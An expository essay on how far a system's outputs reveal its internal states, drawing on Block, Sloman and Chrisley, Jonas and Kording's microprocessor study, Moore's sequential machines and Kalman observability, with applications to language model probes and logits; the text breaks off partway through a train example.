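# What a system's outputs reveal about its internal states

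## Internal states, virtual machines and output channels

People who study an animal, another person or a computer program usually see only its outputs, such as movement, speech or marks on a screen, though much more happens inside it. Philosophers of mind, control engineers, neuroscientists and researchers on language models have all asked how much of that internal activity an observer can infer from the outputs. They share a small set of concepts, and a chess program is enough to introduce most of them.

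Suppose a program plays chess against itself on a computer in a closed room. It examines a million positions a second, chooses a move once a minute, and prints the move on a strip of paper that comes out under the door. The game doesn't depend on the printing and would continue if the paper ran out. From the list of moves, a reader can work out exactly where every piece stands, and the program must hold the same information in some form to keep playing legally. The reader can also make decent guesses. If White gives up a queen and mates four moves later, the program had probably found the mate beforehand. But the program examines about sixty million positions between printed moves, and the strip records almost nothing about them. The reader cannot tell which move came second, how close the choice was, or whether the program calculated the opening or took it from a stored book.

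The program takes no outside input, so if it also makes no random choices, someone with a copy can run it and read every intermediate score without looking at the strip. How much an output reveals depends partly on what the observer already knows about the system.

### Internal states

A system's internal state is everything inside it at a given moment that, together with later inputs, determines what it does next. Block (1996) illustrates this with a two-state machine in *What is Functionalism?*, a paper on the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. The machine receives 1s and 0s, and after each digit it prints whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It starts in state S1, and its other state is S2. A 1 switches it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is.

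Block's first table for this machine contains a slip. On a 0, the machine prints "Odd" in S1 and "Even" in S2. Block points out that it therefore gives a wrong answer if the very first digit is a 0, and adds that its answers are correct once a 1 has come in. Working through the table by hand shows that the trouble is wider. After a 1 and then a 0 the machine is in S2 and prints "Even", although it has received exactly one 1. In fact it is wrong on every 0. Block's second version avoids the fault by dropping 0 as an input. Swapping the two words printed on a 0 also works, and gives this table:

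| State | Input | Prints | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | Odd | S2 |
| S2 | 1 | Even | S1 |
| S1 | 0 | Even | S1 |
| S2 | 0 | Odd | S2 |

S1 means "an even number of 1s so far" and S2 means "an odd number". The machine retains nothing else about its input. Two strings of a thousand digits with the same parity leave it in the same state, so if the same input follows each string, the machine will respond identically.

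An observer can always tell the corrected machine's state from its output, because "Odd" means S2 and "Even" means S1. With Block's original table, the observer would also need to see the digits, because the machine is in S2 when it outputs "Odd" after a 1 but in S1 when it outputs "Odd" after a 0. Control engineers call a system observable when an observer can work out its internal state from its outputs over time, and they have exact tests for this.

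The printed words don't reveal what the machine is made of. For Block, the table fully specifies the nature of S1, so a mechanical state can play the part in a machine of gears and pulleys, and an electronic state can play it in a machine of circuits. But matching the machine's outputs is not enough to be a parity machine. In Block's example, someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. We could pair the bucket's condition and the heat it gives off at the first shout with S1 and "Odd", and those at the second shout with S2 and "Even", so that the bucket matches a short run of the machine. Block denies that the bucket is a parity machine, because the table also covers what would have happened on a different input, and the bucket has no such pattern of responses. Similarly, a finished record of any system's outputs, however long, leaves open what the system would have done with inputs it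 never received.

### Virtual machines

On an ordinary computer, the interesting states are several levels above the hardware. A virtual machine is a running process, such as a chess program or an operating system, that we describe by what it computes rather than by its physics. *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem* (Pollock, 2005) uses a word processor as the example. Starting the program creates a machine for handling text, windows and files. Starting a second copy creates another on the same computer, and one copy may be searching a long document while the user types into the other.

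Suppose the word processor is checking spelling. An engineer could describe the same event by listing the voltages in the computer's circuits, but the list would differ on another brand of computer and might differ on the same one. Pollock notes that if a user types some text, deletes it, does something else in another window and then types it again, the computer may store it at different memory addresses the second time. The process still has the same role, which is to compare each word with a stored list and underline it if it isn't there. "Checking spelling" names that role and supports predictions that a list of voltages is poorly suited to making. For example, if the user adds a surname to the dictionary, the red line under it will vanish on any computer that runs the program.

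Pollock calls the set of physical states that can realize a virtual state its realization class, and requires that no physical state belong to the classes of two different states of the same virtual machine. Someone who knew the classes could therefore infer the virtual state from a complete physical description, but could not infer particular voltages from a virtual state such as "checking spelling".

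An output channel is the route by which a system affects what an observer can see, such as muscles, speech, a screen or a printer. It can be only loosely connected to the process behind it, as Pollock's windows illustrate. A window stays open and still accepts typing when the monitor is off. An e-mail window hidden behind another window can go on listing new messages. Two monitors can display a single window as two patterns of light. On Pollock's account, an event in a virtual machine is the same event as the physical one that realizes it, so an engineer with the right instruments could in principle find the events that don't appear on the screen. The philosophers Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley also start from programs whose output doesn't reveal everything they do when they argue that a mind can do more than its behaviour shows.

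### Bits, entropy and bandwidth

Comparing how much information a system holds with how much it outputs requires a common unit. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948, reprinted 1957) uses the bit, short for "binary digit". A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and three such relays, which have eight joint positions, can store three. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Shannon prefers a logarithmic measure partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one.

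Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and entropy allows for that. It is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer who always bets on heads is rarely surprised.

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. A variant of the parity machine counts 1s from zero to three and then starts over, but still prints only "Odd" or "Even". If its four states are equally likely, its state has an entropy of 2 bits. The printed word rules out two of the four states, so the mutual information between word and state is 1 bit, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If the printer also gets one word in ten wrong at random, the mutual information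 falls to about 0.53 bits. These figures depend on the observer's starting probabilities. The owner of the copied chess program can compute every state in advance, so for that owner the entropy is zero and the strip of paper provides no further information about the state.

The bandwidth of an output channel is the most information it can carry per second or per step. If the chess program always had 32 legal moves and played one move a minute, its moves could carry at most 5 bits a minute, and less if the reader could guess the better moves. If the program gives an 8-bit score to each of its sixty million positions a minute, one minute's scores take up 480 million bits, which would take over 180 years to output at 5 bits a minute. The scores contain less information than that because neighbouring positions have similar scores, but still far more than the moves can carry.

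A slow channel can still transmit a large state if the state stays unchanged for long enough and something sends it out piece by piece. The chess program meets neither condition, because it overwrites its scores within a minute and the printer prints only moves.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, and within each layer the computation at one position in the text can also use information from earlier positions. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. "Internal state" is a broader term that includes everything that affects what the model does next.

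A readout at the end of the stack turns the last position's hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's probability is $e^{z}$, where $z$ is its logit, divided by the sum of $e^{z}$ over all tokens. With just three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then usually samples, drawing one token at random with these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again. A reader sees the chosen token but cannot tell from it whether its probability was 67 per cent or 99.

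Reprocessing every earlier position for each new token would be wasteful, so the software caches intermediate results from those positions, and the layers at the new position read from the cache. Each step can therefore use much more than the last token. Still, the cache depends only on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Anyone with the weights could delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, apart from small rounding differences, but a reader who has only the text could not.

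Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it one sampled token at a time, like any other text, and each token becomes input to every later step. The chain of thought is therefore both an output that an observer may read and part of the input the model uses to produce its answer.

Researchers who want to know what a hidden state holds often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from its numbers. For example, they might run 2,000 sentences through a model, half of them in the past tense, save one hidden state for each, and train the probe on 1,500 of them. If the probe then gets nearly all of the remaining 500 right, the hidden states contain information about tense that a simple classifier can extract. The probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses that information.

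### Three obstacles to inference

A car's dashboard offers an everyday example of each of the main reasons why outputs can fall short.

An internal process may have no effect on one output channel but still affect another. If the wire to a car's fuel gauge breaks and the needle sticks at full, the driver can't learn the fuel level by watching the needle for longer or more closely. But the car eventually stops when the tank is empty, and this is also an output.

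Even when an output channel is reliably connected to a system's internal state, it may be too narrow to show which state the system is in. A car's engine warning light is either on or off, but the car's computer can store hundreds of different fault codes. The lamp responds to all of them, so it doesn't show which one is stored. Some older cars could get around this by flashing the code as a series of blinks, which took more time. This worked because the stored code stayed the same during the blinking, and because the makers had built the car to send it.

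The remaining obstacle is observational equivalence, in which two states or systems give the same outputs for every input that an observer may try. For example, a cable from the gearbox turns one car's speedometer needle, while a small motor driven by an electronic sensor turns another's, but both needles point to 50 when the cars are going 50. Even a driver who tested both at every speed could not tell from the needles which car has the cable. Similarly, a machine that stores the full count of 1s but prints only whether it is odd or even will always give the same outputs as the two-state parity machine.

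The remedy depends on the obstacle. A wider channel would help with the warning light but not with a broken wire. It would help with the speedometers only if the two mechanisms differed in the new readings, in which case they were equivalent only relative to the old, narrower set of outputs.

### What the observer has access to

Equivalence therefore depends on what the observer can get at, and for language models there are three common levels of access.

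Ordinary users see only the outputs, and what they can learn from them depends partly on whether they can choose the inputs. The reader of the chess strip has no control over the game, whereas someone typing into a chatbot can ask the same question in twenty wordings and compare the answers.

Other observers also have the logits, or the scores of the few most likely tokens, which some companies have supplied to programmers. In the chess example, the strip would list a score for every legal move beside the move played. These observers can see when a decision was close, and they may find that two models that wrote the same sentence gave it very different probabilities. They still can't see the steps that led to the scores.

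With full internal access, a researcher can read the weights and every hidden state, train probes, and change some of the numbers partway through a computation to see whether the answer changes. Such an intervention can show that the model uses a piece of information, which a probe alone cannot. But the numbers are unlabeled, so the researcher still has to find out which patterns amount to which operations. An engineer would have the same problem with a complete list of a computer's voltages but no table of realization classes to show which patterns amount to checking spelling.

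## Sloman and Chrisley's argument that a mind can do more than its behaviour shows

Sloman and Chrisley (2003), in *Virtual machines and consciousness*, argue that a mind may contain processes that its behaviour doesn't reveal. They start from the tentative hypothesis that the word "consciousness" has no well-defined meaning but refers to aspects of information processing in people and animals. They try to clarify those aspects by asking how to design a virtual machine that has them. A running program can do a great deal that no user sees, and the same could be true of a mind if it is also a virtual machine or a collection of them.

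### One mental state or many

Functionalism, which Block explained with his parity machine, leaves open how many states a mind is in at once. The parity machine is always in one of its two states. If a mind works the same way, a person has one indivisible mental state at each moment, which covers everything the person sees, wants and remembers. An input then produces an output and replaces that whole state with another. Sloman and Chrisley call this view atomic state functionalism.

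Sloman and Chrisley prefer what they call virtual machine functionalism, the view that a mind has many states at once and that these states affect one another. For example, a woman can be hungry while she half listens to the radio and plans a route to work. Her hunger can grow while the plan stays the same, and it may later interrupt her planning.

In a sense the two views can describe the same machine. Ten parts with two states each have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ joint states, and we could list them all as if each were indivisible. The list would predict the same outputs as a diagram of the ten parts, but it would hide what each part does. If one part registers hunger, being hungry corresponds to 512 entries on the list rather than one. And if one part has no effect on the other nine or on the output, the list consists of 512 pairs, and no outside observer could tell the two states in a pair apart.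 Someone who defines states by what they lead the whole system to do has no reason to count those two states as different, even though they differ on the diagram.

Sloman and Chrisley think that philosophers tend to overlook the version of functionalism with many states, though not all do. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, a paper that argues against functionalism, defines a functional system as a set of subsystems, each with its own inputs, outputs and states, with the outputs of some feeding the inputs of others. It treats this as the standard view.

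Virtual machine functionalism has a restricted and an unrestricted form. In the restricted form, every state must be causally connected to the whole system's inputs and outputs, though possibly through other states. The unrestricted form drops this requirement, so a mind may contain states that inputs don't affect or that have no effect on outputs. Most of the argument about hidden processes depends on whether the unrestricted form is acceptable.

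### Processes that an observer may miss

The least connected of Sloman and Chrisley's cases is a process cut off from everything else in the system. For example, suppose a household robot runs a routine that looks for larger and larger prime numbers. The routine reads no sensor, no other routine uses its results, and it has its own processor, so it doesn't slow anything down. An observer could not find it by watching the robot's behaviour, however long they watched. But the routine is isolated only at the level of the virtual machine. It still uses electricity and gives off heat, so someone with a thermometer might discover that something was running, though probably not that it was looking for primes.

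A process can also take in information without ever passing it on. The robot might record the kitchen temperature every minute in a file that no other routine reads. It would behave exactly like a robot without the file. But the file's contents depend on what has happened in the kitchen, and if a programmer added a routine that reads them, the robot could tell its owner how warm the kitchen was on a day before the routine was added.

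Other processes affect behaviour but pass on only their conclusions. The robot's face recogniser may compare thousands of measurements and then send only the word "Anna" to the speech routines. The robot greets Anna correctly but can't explain how it recognised her, because the measurements never reached those routines. An observer can test which changes to Anna's appearance affect recognition, for instance by showing her to the robot in a wig and then in dark glasses, but several different procedures could produce the same results.

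People seem to be in the robot's position when they understand speech. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, point out that understanding a sentence involves many levels of processing, from sounds through words and grammar to what the speaker intends to convey. All normal speakers use every level, but only expert linguists are aware of them all or can easily become aware of them.

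Even a process that contributes to every output may be far more complex than the relation between inputs and outputs suggests. Suppose a camera system rings a bell whenever someone enters a shop. Before it rings, it works out the person's height, direction and walking speed, and guesses what they have come to buy. A beam of light across the doorway would ring the bell on the same occasions. Someone who knew only when people came in and when the bell rang would have no reason to suspect anything more than the beam. (Block's lookup-table machine, which stores its replies in advance, is the opposite case, because its behaviour suggests much more processing than it does.)

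The evidence for these cases varies in strength. The prime-number routine and the unread file show only that engineers can build such processes, which is no evidence that brains contain any. There is better reason to think that brains pass on conclusions without reasons, since people understand speech and recognise faces without being able to say how. Processing more complex than the task requires exists in software and is at least plausible in brains, but the complexity of the behaviour can't establish it, because the behaviour would look just as simple without the extra processing.

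### Self-monitoring that outruns reports

Sloman and Chrisley's last case is a system that monitors its own internal processing. The states it monitors may change too fast for any output channel to report them fully. Sloman and Chrisley call this "a bandwidth limitation" and infer that the system's experience may be partly ineffable, meaning that the system could never put all of it into words.

Suppose the robot's monitor registers 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts about its visual processing every second, each as likely to be yes as no, and the robot's speech carries 10 bits a second. After a minute the monitor has registered 60,000 bits and the robot has reported 600. If new facts overwrite the old ones, as in the chess program, most of them are lost before the robot can mention them. (People also have limited output rates, and researchers have measured them.)

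Fast change alone doesn't produce this result, since one short sentence can fully describe a light that blinks on and off a million times a second. The monitored states must also be hard to predict, so that a full description of them stays long. The limit applies only to reporting all the facts together. If a questioner asks beforehand about fact 612, the robot can answer completely using one bit a second, which is well within its capacity. So the robot may be able to report any one of the thousand facts even though it can't report them all. "Partly ineffable" seems right if it means that something always gets left out, but it would be wrong if it meant that some particular fact could never be put into words.

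The inference also needs a premise about experience. A security camera with a slow internet connection registers more than it can transmit, and hardly anyone would conclude that it has experiences it can't express. Sloman and Chrisley can reply that the camera doesn't monitor its own processing, but then they have to assume that what a system registers about its own processing is all or part of its experience. The bandwidth argument shows that reports of experience will be incomplete if that assumption is true, but it doesn't support the assumption itself.

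Chrisley and Sloman describe limits on which internal processes a system can monitor. Some sensory details may be constantly overwritten, and others may guide fast movements without leaving a record for "higher level" processing to inspect. Even the person whose brain is using these details cannot access them, unlike details the person notices but has no time to describe. A person may also fail to notice details that they could notice. For example, someone who dimly sees a familiar face reflected in a window may not notice that the experience includes how far away the face is until the face moves closer.

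### Private concepts and public states

Chrisley and Sloman also argue for a kind of ineffability that concerns qualia and is unrelated to speed. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, and many philosophers take them to be private and indescribable. Chrisley and Sloman propose that qualia are properties of the virtual machine states that cause people to talk and think about qualia.

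Suppose two robots, A and B, each sort their own internal states into categories without being taught any. A develops a category it labels $C_a$, and B develops one it labels $C_b$. People define "red" partly by pointing at tomatoes, but nobody has defined these labels by reference to anything both robots can perceive. $C_a$ gets its meaning only from A's other categories and from the process in A that produced them. A can therefore wonder whether B has a state that stands to B as A's $C_a$ state stands to A. But according to Chrisley and Sloman, A can't sensibly wonder whether B has a $C_a$ state, because A's internal sensors classify only A's states. They think this is true even if the robots have the same design and exactly the same history. They compare the question to asking whether two places are the same when they are specified in frames of reference that are moving relative to each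 other.

Gilbert Harman, a philosopher whose account of qualia Chrisley and Sloman compare with their own, would say that A can translate B's states into its own terms. If a state of B's does the same job in B that $C_a$ does in A, then A can understand what it is like for B by thinking of its own corresponding state. Chrisley and Sloman accept that this is one sense of translation, but reply that people who believe in private qualia want a stronger one, in which the two robots must share the same concept and only A can know what it is like to be A. The disagreement seems to me to be less about the robots than about what should count as "the same."

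Chrisley and Sloman conclude that some ways of thinking about qualia are private, but that qualia themselves are not. An outside engineer who understood A's design could identify the state that A labels $C_a$, describe it, and check whether B was in a state of the same type. The engineer could do this without having A's concept, which a faster output channel would not make available to B.

### Evolution, Ryle and undetectable processes

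Evolution gives a reason to doubt that brains contain processes with no effect on behaviour. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and natural selection should gradually remove anything that uses energy without helping survival. Sloman and Chrisley reply that such a process could be a side effect of something useful, and that a process with no use now could acquire one later. The sound of a heartbeat, for example, is a side effect that selection can't remove without changing the heart, and doctors eventually learned to use it in diagnosis.

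These replies explain how useless processes might arise and survive, but they don't make it likely that many exist or that any are large. The objection is much weaker against processes that pass on only their conclusions. An animal benefits from recognising a predator in time whether or not it can explain how, so selection can favour the process without favouring any ability to report its steps.

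A philosopher may instead accept that disconnected processes exist but deny that they are mental. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that when we call someone vain, or say that he knows French, we are describing what he would do in various circumstances, not reporting hidden events behind his behaviour. This is close to the restricted form of virtual machine functionalism. On this view, the robot's temperature file exists, but the robot doesn't know how warm the kitchen was last Tuesday until something can read the file.

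Human memory shows that this position allows for more hidden content than it may seem to. Someone may not think of a childhood kitchen for forty years and then remember it on smelling floor polish. The memory had no effect during those years, but it would have had one if the smell had come sooner, so it met the restricted requirement all along. The two forms of the view differ only on states that no input could bring out. Calling those states mental may be partly a choice about how to use the word, but that choice doesn't affect whether they exist.

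A verificationist, who holds that a claim has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it, will ask what it means to say that an undetectable process is running. Sloman and Chrisley answer that the engineer who built the system knows that the process is running. This seems a good answer for software, because the engineer has the source code. Sloman and Chrisley add that programmers often make normally inaccessible states temporarily detectable while testing and debugging, though observing them always risks altering them. But then the process is undetectable only to people who lack the engineer's knowledge and tools. Nobody built the human brain, so nobody has comparable knowledge of it. The engineer's case shows that the idea of an undetectable process makes sense, but it gives no way to check whether people have such processes.

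### Why reading the hardware may not be enough

Sloman and Chrisley doubt that an observer could avoid all these difficulties by opening the system up. Working out a virtual machine from the physical events that realize it resembles what programmers call "decompiling". Sloman and Chrisley argue that this can take an impractical amount of computation or require concepts that we don't have.

A compiler translates human-readable code into the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and a decompiler is designed to reverse the translation. Suppose a bank's program warns customers whose balance falls below zero. The compiled version loads a number from memory, compares it with zero and jumps to another instruction if the number is negative. A decompiler can recover the comparison and the jump, but the instructions don't show that the number is money or that the customer owes it to the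 bank. An investigator who had never heard of debt would have trouble working that out.

The decompiler at least starts from a list of instructions. Someone who starts from physical measurements is like the engineer with an unlabelled list of voltages. A chip with 3,510 transistors, each either on or off, has $2^{3510}$ conceivable joint states, or roughly $10^{1056}$. Most of them never occur, but there are still far too many to check one by one, so an investigator would have to look for structure.

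Sloman had already made a similar point in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996). He wrote that neither behaviour, introspection nor neurophysiology gives direct insight into most of what happens in the mind's virtual machines. He noted that simulated evolution sometimes produced neural networks that could control robots but seemed impossible to understand, and he compared them to old software that had grown for years without discipline. He thought such systems might still be understood, because a design that makes no sense at one level of description may have important features at a higher level, which people could discover if they developed the right concepts.

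### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, came close to testing this directly. They took a chip that engineers understand completely and asked whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how it works. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Another team had already built a simulation of the chip from microscope photographs of its circuits. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire at each moment.

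Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. They said in advance that a successful analysis would lead towards the hierarchy that engineering students learn. In this hierarchy, the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out using registers (small stores for numbers) and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

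Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damage to any of another 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so there is a small error.) The transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that one game may need during start-up when another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The 1,565 transistors that none of the games needed may still matter later in a game or in another program.

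The researchers also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as others have looked for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found a few whose activity was strongly related to brightness. Because the chip's design is known, we can tell that the five examples they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. The relationship probably reflected differences between stages of the game. Probes of language models could likewise find activity that correlates with a feature of the output but has no direct role in producing it.

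Other analyses gave results that closely resembled those from brains. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in several regions of the chip, they found rhythms that differed from region to region. Neuroscientists have suggested that similar rhythms in brains are a clue to how regions compute and communicate, but the chip's rhythms were by-products that revealed little about the flow of information. An analysis of the chip's wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

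Granger causality did somewhat better. This method tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the future activity of another, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

In the analysis that used all the transistors at once, Jonas and Kording looked for a few patterns that together would account for most of the activity. They put the recording in a table $X$, with transistors along one side and moments along the other, and approximated it as a product

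$$X \approx WH$$

in which $W$ gives each transistor's share in each pattern, $H$ gives the strength of each pattern at each moment, and neither contains negative numbers. They used six patterns, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some of the patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

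These were real features of the processor, and the method found them without the researchers specifying what to look for. But the researchers could recognise them only by comparing them with a list of 25 known signals. Without the concept of a clock signal, they would have seen a regular pulse but not known what it was for. This is probably the study's clearest illustration of Sloman and Chrisley's claim that an observer may lack the necessary concepts.

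Jonas and Kording's study doesn't show that the task is intractable. They say the problem lies in neuroscientists' current approaches, and they suggest what would have helped. If they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip executed, the damage experiments would have been more informative. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. They also recommend methods that look explicitly for hierarchy or compare several processors. Their own tests were narrow. The simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play the games for long, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls, so the games ran without a player. They used mostly classic methods and allow that newer ones might add some insight.

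The study also did not examine the virtual machines that would interest Sloman and Chrisley most. Its standard of success was an account of registers and adders. The same transistors run all three games, which differ in the instructions that the processor reads from memory. An investigator who understood the whole processor would still have to discover that some of the numbers passing through it stood for the position of a barrel or the number of lives left.

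It is harder to say how much of this applies to brains. Brains have many types of neuron and are noisy, while the chip has one type of transistor and is deterministic. Jonas and Kording think most such differences should make the chip easier to analyse, so a method that fails on it is suspect. But they also accept that one should be sceptical about generalizing from processors to brains, and a method could work better on evolved tissue than on a circuit designed by a small team.

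*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the study to question whether examining the brain's hardware is the best way to discover the processes that govern behaviour. This is compatible with Sloman and Chrisley's emphasis on how little behaviour reveals. An investigator who knows that a chip is running *Pitfall* knows what the circuits must accomplish, which greatly narrows the search, even though many different programs could produce the same pictures.

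Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a more hopeful procedure, in which investigators test a chip one module at a time, describe what each module does, and then use the wiring diagram to arrange the descriptions into a hierarchy that might satisfy an electrical engineer. It points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether such a hierarchy would summarize the brain at all.

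## Mathematical results on recovering a hidden state from outputs

Several mathematical results assume that the observer already knows the system's rules and lacks only its present state. This is an easier position than that of someone investigating a chip or a brain, who has to discover how it works. Even when the rules are known, the outputs don't always reveal the state, but mathematicians can often show exactly when they do.

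### Moore's four-state machine

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), whose title refers to thought experiments, the mathematician Edward F. Moore described a machine with four states. The machine always shows the output that belongs to its current state. It then receives a 0 or a 1 and moves according to this table:

| State | Shows | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
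| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The observer has the table and chooses the inputs, but doesn't know which state the machine starts in.

If an observer knows that the machine is in one of two states, at most one input is enough to tell which. State 4 shows a 1 and the others show a 0. An input of 0 separates 1 from 2, because state 1 moves to 4 and shows a 1, while state 2 moves to 1 and shows a 0. The same input separates 2 from 3, and an input of 1 separates 1 from 3.

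But if the machine shows a 0 and the observer knows nothing else, it could be in state 1, 2 or 3, and the first input always merges two of these candidates. An input of 0 sends both 1 and 3 to state 4, and an input of 1 sends both 1 and 2 to state 3. Once two candidates have moved to the same state, no later output can distinguish them. The observer can sometimes identify the starting state, since a 0 after an input of 0 means that the machine started in state 2. But no sequence of inputs is guaranteed to identify it, even if the observer picks each input after seeing the latest output.

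No two of these states are equivalent, and each affects what the machine shows. But the display has too few possible values to identify the state in one reading, and the machine erases some of the differences between states before the observer can take another.

The machine's current state is easier to determine than its original state. If the machine shows a 0, receives a 0 and then shows a 1, it must be in state 4, and if it shows another 0, it must be in state 1. The inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 bring the machine to state 3 from any starting state, so an observer who enters them can know the current state without looking at the display or learning anything about the original state.

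A second copy of the machine in the same unknown state removes the problem. Suppose both copies show a 0, and the observer gives one a 0 and the other a 1. If both copies now show a 0, they started in state 2. If both show a 1, they started in state 3. If only the copy that received the 0 shows a 1, they started in state 1. The two copies together identify the state because input 0 merges states 1 and 3, while input 1 merges states 1 and 2.

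Software is easy to copy, so a programmer can save a program's entire memory, try an input, then restore the memory and try another. A chatbot user can do something similar by pasting the same text into several new conversations and asking a different question in each. Researchers can't do this with people, because answering a question about their mood makes people think about it, and a researcher can't return them to their earlier state to ask something else.

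### Machines of unknown size

Moore also considered an observer who doesn't have the table. He proved that whatever finite experiment the observer performs on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment could tell the two apart. Suppose an observer feeds a million digits into the corrected form of Block's parity machine and gets the right answer every time. A different machine could give the same million answers while also counting the digits, then print "Odd" for every digit after that. It would need many more states to do the counting, so an observer who knew a limit on the number of states could stop after a finite number of inputs. This also bears on how much finite safety tests can establish.

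An observer who could try every input still might not learn how many states a machine has. For example, a counter that runs from zero to three but shows only "Odd" or "Even" has four states. Zero and two both show "Even", and an input of 1 takes both to an odd count, so no input can distinguish them.

The following procedure finds all such cases. We put states with the same output in the same group, then split any group whose members move to different groups on some input, and repeat until no group splits. For the counter, zero and two start in one group, and one and three in the other. An input of 1 sends both members of each group to the other group, so neither group splits and the procedure stops with two groups. For Moore's machine, states 1, 2 and 3 start in one group and state 4 in another. An input of 0 sends states 1 and 3, but not state 2, to state 4's group, which separates state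 2 from the other two. An input of 1 sends state 3 there but not state 1, so all four states end up separate.

Treating each final group as a single state gives the minimal machine, the smallest one with the same behaviour. For the counter, this is the two-state parity machine. Two possible histories lead to the same state of a minimal machine exactly when no further input would make the outputs differ. For a finite machine with a known starting state, the minimal machine is unique apart from the names of its states.

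Outputs can therefore establish no more than the minimal machine, however many tests the observer runs. This machine keeps every difference that could affect future behaviour and leaves out the rest, including any process as isolated as the robot's prime-number routine.

Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, proves a related result about Turing machines, idealized computers whose central unit has finitely many states and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Every Turing machine has a counterpart that behaves the same way but has no two internal states that give rise to the same behaviour. The proof takes two states that behave alike and redirects the steps that lead to one of them, one at a time, so that they lead to the other. Once no step leads to a state, that state can be removed. In the counter, for example, we could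 redirect the step from one to two so that it goes back to zero, which would make both two and three unreachable.

Malicki applies this theorem to the view, first proposed by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that mental states are the internal states of a Turing machine. If behaviour is the only evidence about which machine a mind is, the counterpart fits that evidence as well as the original does, and behaviour alone identifies every state of the counterpart. Malicki concludes that Putnam's view, taken by itself, lets mental states reduce to behaviour. He accepts that the original may be the correct model, but says that choosing it requires further arguments. An engineer with the source code has such an argument, so the theorem doesn't undermine Sloman and Chrisley's claim that the engineer knows about the prime-number routine.

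The theorem also assumes that an observer can see everything on the tape at every step, because it counts all of this as "behaviour". That is reasonable if the tape represents the outside world. But Malicki extends the conclusion to theories in which the tape is the mind's own memory. An observer would then have to read the memory itself, which can't be done from a person's speech or movements.

### Kalman's test for observability

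Many systems have states made of continuously varying quantities, such as positions and temperatures, which a table can't list. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman developed a test of whether outputs determine the state of such a system. The basic version applies to linear systems, in which each quantity at the next step is a weighted sum of the quantities now:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t$$

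Here $x_t$ is a list of the $n$ quantities that make up the state, $y_t$ is the output, and $A$ and $C$ are tables of fixed weights. The observer knows $A$ and $C$ and sees $y_0$, $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on. Since $y_1 = CAx_0$ and $y_2 = CA^2x_0$, each output gives one or more equations for the starting state. Stacking them produces the observability matrix:

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

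The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the version that *Reconstructing Quantum States and Expectations via Dynamical Tomography* (2025) borrows for physics, the outputs distinguish any two starting states if and only if the rank is $n$. The matrix can stop at $CA^{n-1}$ because all later rows are weighted sums of the earlier ones, so if $n$ successive readings don't determine the state, further readings won't either.

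Take a train moving along a straight track at a constant velocity. Its state has two parts, position and velocity. Each second the velocity stays the same and the position increases by the velocity, so

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

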